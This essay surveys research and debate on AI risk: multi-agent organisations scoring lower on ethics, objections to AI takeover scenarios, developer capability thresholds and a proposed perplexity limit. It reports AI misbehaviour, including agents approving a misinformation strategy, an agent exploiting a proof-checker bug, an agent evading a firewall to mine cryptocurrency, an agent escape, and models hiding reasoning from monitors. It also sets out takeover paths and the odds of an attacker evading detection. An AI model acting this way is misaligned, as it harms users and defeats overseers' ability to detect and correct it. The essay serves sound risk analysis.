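Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested groups on business problems that had no clean answer. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They compared a single agent with an AI organisation built from copies of the same model, on 12 tasks in which an unethical choice could bring a better business result:

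- In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted to make more profit. The agents had roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern, and emailed one another. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a real company.
- In the other two, a project manager and several coders wrote software. One program recommended news articles, some of them false, and the false ones tended to get more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

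For the software, the researchers measured results such as views and missed cases of sepsis. For the proposals, one AI grader scored the business value and another scored how well the proposal followed the principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business but worse on ethics. Their proposals scored an average of 2.9 points lower on an ethics scale from 1 to 7.

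An AI grader might be rewarding cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know which proposals came from an organisation, and were told to judge what each would do if carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, compared with the AI grader's 0.42 and 0.85. People also rated the single agents' proposals higher, but by a somewhat smaller margin. The raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, and their scores for individual proposals agreed only moderately with the AI grader's (a correlation of 0.57).

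Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. This accounts for about a fifth of the gap. When the researchers left out the refusals, the organisations were still 2.3 points behind.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. The manager split the job into pieces, and an agent with a narrow piece, such as a financial projection, did it without thinking about who might get hurt. Agents with broader roles emailed their concerns, but the other agents ignored them and then stopped including them in messages. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced program itself.

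These failures didn't require any agent to have a bad goal. Each agent did its own job, and none had the job of considering ethics. Human organisations fail in this way too, and the researchers drew their scenarios from such failures. The bank task is based on Countrywide Financial, an American lender that paid more than $300 million in a settlement over discriminatory loans.

The effect depends a lot on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed as large on the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group.

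The business advantage on the consulting tasks also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the word "effective" in the paper's title harder to interpret, because some of the older organisations' advantage may have come from a willingness to propose things that a single agent wouldn't, rather than from skill at working together. An organisation of agents that has an advantage over a single agent only when it behaves less ethically is unlikely to outperform a consultancy that has to stay within the law. No human consultancy worked on the same brief, so we don't know how its proposals would have compared.

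### Reviewers and structure

*Aligning AI Teams*, a November 2026 study by Srinivasan and colleagues, looked for the cause of this behaviour on software and consulting tasks. It attributed much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

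The gap also didn't depend strongly on the organisation's size or structure. The researchers sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and email contacts. But when fewer agents had instructions to ignore ethics, the proposals scored higher on ethics and lower on business. The researchers suggest other remedies, such as agents that monitor the rest and constraints on the organisation as a whole, but leave them for future work.

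Once identical agents had separate roles, they failed to handle problems that fell between those roles. This is relevant to the idea that copies of one AI would cooperate better than people because they share the same goals and training.

A group of agents can also coordinate well on something its owners never asked for. Barres and colleagues mention about 1,200 OpenAI agents that did so before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Few human conspiracies have had that many members, but this was a real event rather than an experiment, so it provides no human baseline.

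## Could institutions still stop a system that outperformed them?

Premise 3 of the risk argument is that nobody could reliably stop an AI that was better than every existing organisation at research, persuasion and planning. There are several reasons to doubt this. People may already be close to the limit of what is possible at some of these tasks, and some things can't be found out just by thinking. People may also never give the AI the access it would need, and they would have AI of their own.

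These objections are about competence and power, so we can assume for the sake of argument that the AI has a bad goal and wants control.

### How much better could an AI be?

No machine will ever beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The best human players already play as well as the game allows. Grace gives another example, forks, which she guesses are already 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as good.

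Very complicated tasks can also leave little room to improve on human performance. Grace doubts that AI will predict the weather much further ahead than people do now, because tiny errors grow quickly in a chaotic system like the atmosphere. In a simplified system where errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are near the limit at both abilities, which matter for risk.

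The forecasting prediction has held up so far, since the best AI systems roughly match the best human forecasters but haven't clearly passed them. AI has beaten debaters and canvassers at persuasion, but only in experiments where agreeing cost people pennies at most, so the prediction about self-interest remains untested. An earlier test let people give up a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised it because people often give to charity anyway. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also listed election manipulation among the dangers that many people had expected from AI but that hadn't arrived.

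A small advantage can still decide a long contest. Suppose an AI and its opponents compete in 101 equally important rounds, and the AI has a 55% chance of winning each. It has an 84% chance of winning most of them, and with 1,001 rounds the chance rises to 99.9%. This assumes that the rounds are independent and that the AI can survive a defeat, which it might not if people responded by switching it off.

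Some abilities also seem to leave AI plenty of room to surpass humans. AI found nearly one thousand security holes in the core of Linux, in code that anyone could read and that professional programmers had been checking for years. Limited room to surpass humans is therefore a better objection to scenarios in which an AI gains power by persuasion than to those in which it gains power by hacking.

### Who would give it access?

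An AI starts without property, public office or legal standing. Grace points out that a person's power depends heavily on things like these, including whether they have a job or a vote. Nobody pays an AI wages, and its owners keep whatever its work earns. Employers also have a reason to prefer people, because they can't check what an AI values.

Intelligence seems to bring people fairly modest rewards. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. She also notes that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. An AI could exceed average human intelligence by much more than Mensa's members do, but it would also start with much less than they have.

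Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think people can and should intervene to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Computer security already has methods for doing this. The principle of "least privilege" gives a program only the access its task requires, so a program that schedules a hospital's operations can read the surgeons' calendars but not the payroll. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

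But people may hand over the access themselves because doing so is profitable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose control this way without any AI plotting to take it. They argue that the economy serves people reasonably well today because it depends on their labour and spending. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces), and about 60% of GDP pays for labour.

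If an AI can choose suppliers better and faster than a company's buyers, the company has a strong reason to let it. A rival that has a person check every order will be slower and may go out of business. As companies need fewer workers, strikes become less effective, and people without wages have little spending to withhold in a boycott. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can also spend their profits lobbying against rules that would reverse the trend.

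People might live comfortably on shares or a basic income while AI made more and more of the decisions. In a worse case, the AI economy could outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to have the opposite effect, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is driverless cars. Waymo has a cautious safety culture and leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and closed.

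Each account could be right about different industries. A car crash is public and expensive for the company that causes it. Harm that appears years later or falls on others costs the company little unless a regulator makes it pay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and mention American meatpacking and steamboats as industries where companies competed by neglecting safety. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap because armies are among the institutions best able to stop a takeover and face great pressure to keep up with their rivals.

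Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that hardly anybody in the gradual disempowerment scenario fights back. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real people organise, protest and elect governments that promise to undo changes. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

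Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think the pressures on the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another and make resistance hard to sustain. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth loss of human power is less likely. People could still lose control, though, because a country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't.

An AI might also take access that nobody gave it. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026) describes ROME, an agent that researchers linked to Alibaba were training. ROME got around a firewall, found idle chips and used them to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The essay also mentions Truth Terminal, a chatbot that acquired more than $1 million in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. But its human creator controlled the wallet, so this is a better example of people granting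 access than of an AI taking it.

### When the defenders have AI too

By the time an AI could outperform today's banks and police forces, those institutions would have better AI than they have now. Grace makes a similar point about art. An AI that made pictures on its own would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly any faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022.

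Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. They make an exception for tasks like chess, where a person working with a program can do little better than play the moves it suggests, but they think few real-world tasks are like this. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, people automate the parts that must be fast and keep control of the rest.

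People who are much more worried about AI accept some of this. In a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team, who wrote a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They mean AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They disagree mainly about what happens after that.

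Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects defenders' own AI systems to protect them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. In their summary, LeCun argues that an AI built to manipulate people would be talking to their AI assistants, which would be at least as clever and would block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

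Spam is easier to defend against, though, because a missed message usually does little harm and can be used to improve the filter. An AI that broke into a power company's network might do its damage in minutes, while the company might need weeks to install an existing patch.

An AI could also make many attempts with little effort. If it made ten million, defenders could keep its chance of any success below 5% only if each attempt had less than about a one in 200 million chance of getting through, and no filter is that good. But defenders don't have to block every attempt, because each one might also expose the attacker.

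Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, gives the AI away with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. If the AI keeps trying until one of these happens, its chance of succeeding first is s/(s + d). With one attempt in 1,000 succeeding and one in 100 giving it away, the AI has about a 9% chance. If only one attempt in 10,000 gives it away, its chance rises to 91%. The result depends on how well the AI can hide compared with how well it can attack, and on whether people can shut it down once they catch it. When OpenAI's agent escaped in July, the company took a week to notice.

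The defenders also need AI they can trust. If a bank's security system is a copy of the model attacking it, the two might cooperate. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a LessWrong post, adds that an attacker could trick the monitoring AI, and that AI systems can hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text.

An experiment described by Genewein and colleagues gives some support to both sides. A group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. But several agents objected on their own initiative. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able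 to punish the cheats or call in a human, which suggests that honest AIs also need abilities like these to defend anyone.

### What an AI couldn't know

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks a misaligned superintelligence would fail to take over the world even if there were no safeguards against it. In *2023* (2026), an essay named after the year he formed his views, he imagines a dry, mountainous planet that is about to get an atmosphere and rain. He argues that nobody could work out from a map exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years, and that they would have to wait and see.

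The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when no calculation can reach its result sooner than the process itself does. Ball thinks this can happen in any complex system, such as a cell or an economy. Scientists therefore have to run experiments and entrepreneurs have to start companies, which takes time and money however clever they are.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* accepts this, but argues that an AI would only have to handle complex systems better than people do, and might not need to predict them at all. Someone who wants water in a particular valley can dig a canal, and people have driven many species to extinction without being able to predict what an ecosystem will do.

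Ball also argues that much important knowledge is out of reach. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC keeps many of its methods secret, and some of its knowledge is unwritten because no single employee understands the whole process. *It's Time* replies that people steal secrets constantly. Nine TSMC engineers took more than 1,000 photos of diagrams of its 2-nanometre process, and at least eight Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project.

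These thefts don't fully answer the objection. Diagrams contain only the part of TSMC's knowledge that somebody had written down. Soviet scientists had detailed information about the American bomb by 1945, but they still had to build a reactor and make plutonium, and didn't test a bomb until 1949.

An AI could also leave TSMC alone and buy its chips. It would then need the company's staff to stay alive and keep working. This would give it a good reason not to attack everyone suddenly, but wouldn't stop it from gaining influence slowly.

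Ball lists four obstacles (capital, unpredictable systems, hidden knowledge and human oversight) and thinks an AI would fail because it would have to overcome them all. If it had an even chance against each, and the four were independent, its overall chance would be about 6%. But money can buy secrets, and secrets can help someone get around oversight, so an AI that overcame one obstacle would be more likely to overcome the rest. If all four depended on the same ability, its overall chance would be close to 50%.

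### Limits and delays

Genewein and colleagues separate the limits that would apply to any ASI from the obstacles to building one. An ASI couldn't send a signal faster than light, or make every living cell grow faster by thinking about it. It also couldn't write a program that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will ever stop, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

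Limits like these are certain, but they don't protect institutions much. Even an ASI couldn't play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many possible games, yet ordinary chess programs beat every human. To show that an institution was safe, theorists would have to prove that an AI couldn't find even a good approximate solution, which they can rarely do.

The obstacles to building an ASI are less certain and may matter more:

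| Obstacle | Why it might slow AI down | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good text to train on | Simulations and text that AI writes |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient models |
| Methods | Today's neural networks may not be enough even for AGI | New methods, which AI might help to find |
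| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Human concepts | An AI that learns from people's ideas may be unable to form new ones | Groups of AIs, or learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to score general ability above the human level | AI that designs and runs the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead governments to limit AI | Competition between companies and between countries |

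Genewein and colleagues consider the size of each effect an open question. As evidence that research gets harder, they cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more researchers is expensive and takes years, whereas a company with an AI that does research well could probably run 20 times as many copies of it within hours by taking computers away from other work. The copies would still have to wait for their experiments.

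A slowdown is the one obstacle that governments could create on purpose. It would work best early, while governments were still more capable than the AI they wanted to limit.

### UberTool

If one company overcame all these obstacles, its rivals might do so at about the same time. To illustrate this, the economist Robin Hanson, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, asked readers to imagine an investor who receives a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep most of the improvements secret and use them to make still better tools, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

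A firm would need extraordinary growth to match the output of the world economy. If it produced $1 billion a year and doubled its output annually, it would take between 17 and 18 years to match a world economy of $120 trillion that grew by 3% a year. If it doubled its output every month, it would take about 17 months.

Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s, partly to make its own engineers more productive. The laboratory's ideas had wide influence, but it didn't take over the world.

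Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's engineers got better screens and a mouse but still did most of the difficult thinking with the same brains. An AI that improved AI wouldn't have this limit, because each better version could make the next improvement.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of each view. METR thinks AI caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, so the loop Yudkowsky described has probably started. But no company has left the others behind. OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. Outsiders can't be sure the race is this close, because both companies have stronger unreleased models.

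### Cortés and Pizarro

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small groups have sometimes taken over whole regions with only a modest advantage. His examples include the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and in August 1521 he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. The Spanish had steel, horses, guns and experience. Pizarro knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage, while Atahualpa knew of no similar case.

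These advantages weren't enough by themselves. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He came back with tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In the meantime smallpox had reached the city and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro invaded. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro found allies among the losing side and the peoples the Incas had conquered.

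For AI, the most instructive part of Cortés's conquest is the role of his allies. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to join him, since they wanted to defeat an enemy and couldn't know how much power the Spanish would later have over them. A government losing a war might have equally sensible reasons to give an AI control of its weapons, and the AI would then have military power even if it had never outperformed an army.

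An AI would have no obvious equivalent of smallpox unless it could design a disease. Computers wouldn't catch that disease, much as many of the Spanish were immune to smallpox, but the AI would still need people to keep the power on. The Spanish could also get ships and men from a country the Aztecs couldn't attack, whereas an AI would at first run on machines that people own and can unplug.

The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. History shows that a small force can defeat a much larger institution by exploiting its enemies and bad luck, but it is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed.

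### What each objection changes

| Objection | Main effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks have little headroom | A lower probability of takeover | An AI may never get far ahead at persuasion or forecasting, though it could at hacking |
| AI lacks affordances | A slower takeover | The AI has to wait for access, but people have reasons to grant it |
| Defenders will have AI too | A higher level of capability required | The AI has to beat institutions that have improved, provided their own AI is on their side |
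| Some knowledge takes experiments or is hard to get | A slower takeover | An AI can speed up thinking more than it can speed up the world |
| Progress is spread across many companies | A slower takeover, and probably not by a single AI | Rivals catch up before anyone has a decisive lead |

The conquests work in the other direction, because they suggest that an AI with human allies would need less capability than one without.

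Most of these objections therefore delay a takeover or make it harder without ruling it out. *What if superintelligence is just weak* interprets Hanson's argument this way, as being about how fast AI takes off and how widely it spreads, and criticises Ball for treating similar points as a refutation. That is a little unfair to Ball, because the obstacles he describes would together also make a takeover less likely, though his argument doesn't show that they would last.

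Speed still matters a great deal. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

If progress is slow enough for people to learn from small failures, they may be able to fix the worst problems before an AI is capable enough to exploit them. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions would meanwhile be using AI to replace the staff who might have noticed the problems.

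## Which capability thresholds do developers use to judge danger?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually learn what their new models can do before any government, rival or customer does. Each has published a safety framework that lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it plans to take when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those precautions start.

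None of the three companies has a threshold for a model that outperforms institutions in general. Their closest thresholds concern research, where they compare a model with a whole team or with the speed of their own past research. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for persuasion.

### What the frameworks treat as dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is older, from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. These are the thresholds that matter most for a comparison with institutions, in simplified wording:

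| Company and ability | A model reaches the threshold if it | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI and weapons | An organisation |
| Anthropic, autonomous action | Has enough access, independence and skill at deception to make serious sabotage plausible | None |
| OpenAI, research (High) | Helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | An individual |
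| OpenAI, research (Critical) | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | An individual, or the company's past speed |
| OpenAI, hacking (Critical) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | The organisations that defend them |
| Google DeepMind, research | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | A team |
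| Google DeepMind, persuasion | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | None |

Of these thresholds, OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking comes closest to a direct contest with institutions, because the model has to get past defences that banks or power companies maintain. Google DeepMind's research threshold includes cost, which most definitions of superintelligence leave out.

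The thresholds for weapons are much lower. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry if it helps a novice make a known weapon more than the tools available in 2021 could. Nielsen worries about this kind of danger, where a model could give such help and still be worse than any professional laboratory.

Developers don't always have a response ready when a model crosses a threshold. When OpenAI published its framework, it hadn't yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and has since released Astra.

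### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

An older version of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, set a threshold for research speed. It defined "dramatic acceleration" as a year in which the effective compute behind the world's best model grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which it rounded to 1,000. The company would cross the threshold if it observed or expected this growth.

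The same version had a lower threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic replaced that comparison when it rewrote the policy in early 2026, and had updated the research threshold again by its August *Risk Report* (2026).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

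METR had reached a similar view from older evidence in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's statement is partly a forecast, so no test of today's models could confirm it. It is still worth taking seriously, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors.

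The threshold measures the combined speed of people and models, so meeting it doesn't show that AI has outperformed Anthropic's researchers. That speed would also rise if the staff had better ideas or more chips, although METR attributes most of the recent gain to AI.

It also doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces several complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei answered by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. The current policy relies heavily on risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review.

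### What happened to persuasion

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. The framework defined the most dangerous level as a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi counts the removal among several downgrades of important risks. OpenAI now deals with political persuasion mainly through rules on how people may use its products.

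By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk) lists this among the misuse risks in the current version. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 policy because it thought nobody understood the ability well enough, and its 2026 rewrite didn't add a threshold for it.

Typed persuasion is one of the few abilities at which AI has outperformed professionals in direct tests, yet only one of the three companies has a threshold for it. OpenAI's criteria may explain why. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Most of the change in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had worn off within ten months, so it was neither instantaneous nor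 irremediable.

But an AI that persuaded one engineer to give it access might do permanent damage in an afternoon. The criterion also makes it hard to track the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no single step is sudden.

### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more general kind of threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

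They think an AI vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

They also have a commercial reason to want common rules, since the September pause delayed OpenAI while its rivals kept working. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they haven't set a number for the first limit, and that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

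To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Developers now monitor models largely by reading their chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers might have to replace this method before they could pass the limit. He expects current alignment checks to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested.

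### Perplexity in three words

Altman and Brockman's preferred yardstick is perplexity, alongside other tests. It is another way of writing a model's pretraining loss, so lower is better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. The expression inside the outer brackets is the loss, also called the log-perplexity. The function exp reverses the logarithm.

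Suppose the text is "rain stopped play", and each word is one token:

| Word | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| stopped | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| play | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The average of the last column is 1.39, and exp(1.39) is about 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct word would score 1.

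OpenAI's model that began solving open problems had a loss of 0.76, which is a perplexity of about 2.1 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. On the same assumption, that range is a perplexity of about 2, so predicting each token would be about as hard as predicting a coin toss. At the recent pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, the loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69.

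Nobody knows the lowest possible score on ordinary text. Even a perfect predictor would score 2 on fair coin tosses, and ordinary text must be partly unpredictable too. Pachocki warns that near that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so a limit set slightly too low could let through a much more capable model than anyone intended.

Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so such a rule may miss some of the most capable systems.

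### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's data and wants to work on shared measures, but he thinks a limit on loss would miss too much, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

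| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure. They usually want their models to score well on tests, but this limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse at prediction than it is. For instance, they might leave some material out of pretraining and teach it later.

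A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with the score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that growing awareness of the tests makes these results harder to interpret. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

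Kaplan would combine several measures instead:

- benchmarks of capability after all training has finished
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up research
- outside auditors who work inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor

These would be harder to game together than one number, but they would leave more room for argument about whether a company had crossed the threshold. Perplexity scores can be disputed too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable, since the scores depend on the text and on how each model splits it into tokens.

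### Predicting text and outperforming institutions

Perplexity is an awkward basis for limiting AI relative to people, because AI surpassed them on this measure years ago. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next token and found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. That model could barely hold a conversation and could not have run an organization such as a charity.

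Loss is still some evidence of ability. Predicting the next line of a program requires inferring what the programmer was trying to do, and OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics as their loss fell. But Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Falling loss is a reason to expect new abilities, but developers have to run other tests to find out what they are.

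Perplexity is even less informative about organisations. Two groups of agents built on the same pretrained model would have the same perplexity, even if one ran a chain of shops well and the other ran it badly. Much of the difference would come from later training, memory, division of labour and the agents' willingness to check one another's work, none of which perplexity measures.

### Safe because the models weren't capable enough

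Anthropic's August *Risk Report* argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one knew about. It also thought its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from less pervasive misalignment.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected higher risk. Examples missing from the public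 version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

If METR is right, safety depends heavily on measuring capability correctly and continuing to measure it as models improve. Better monitoring or alignment could protect people from a model more capable than expected. But if limited capability is the main protection, a test that misses a dangerous ability also invalidates the main reason for thinking the model is safe. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities change suddenly with scale.

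### Models that outsiders can't test

Most public tests cover only publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger, unreleased ones. Even the public models are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their November update.

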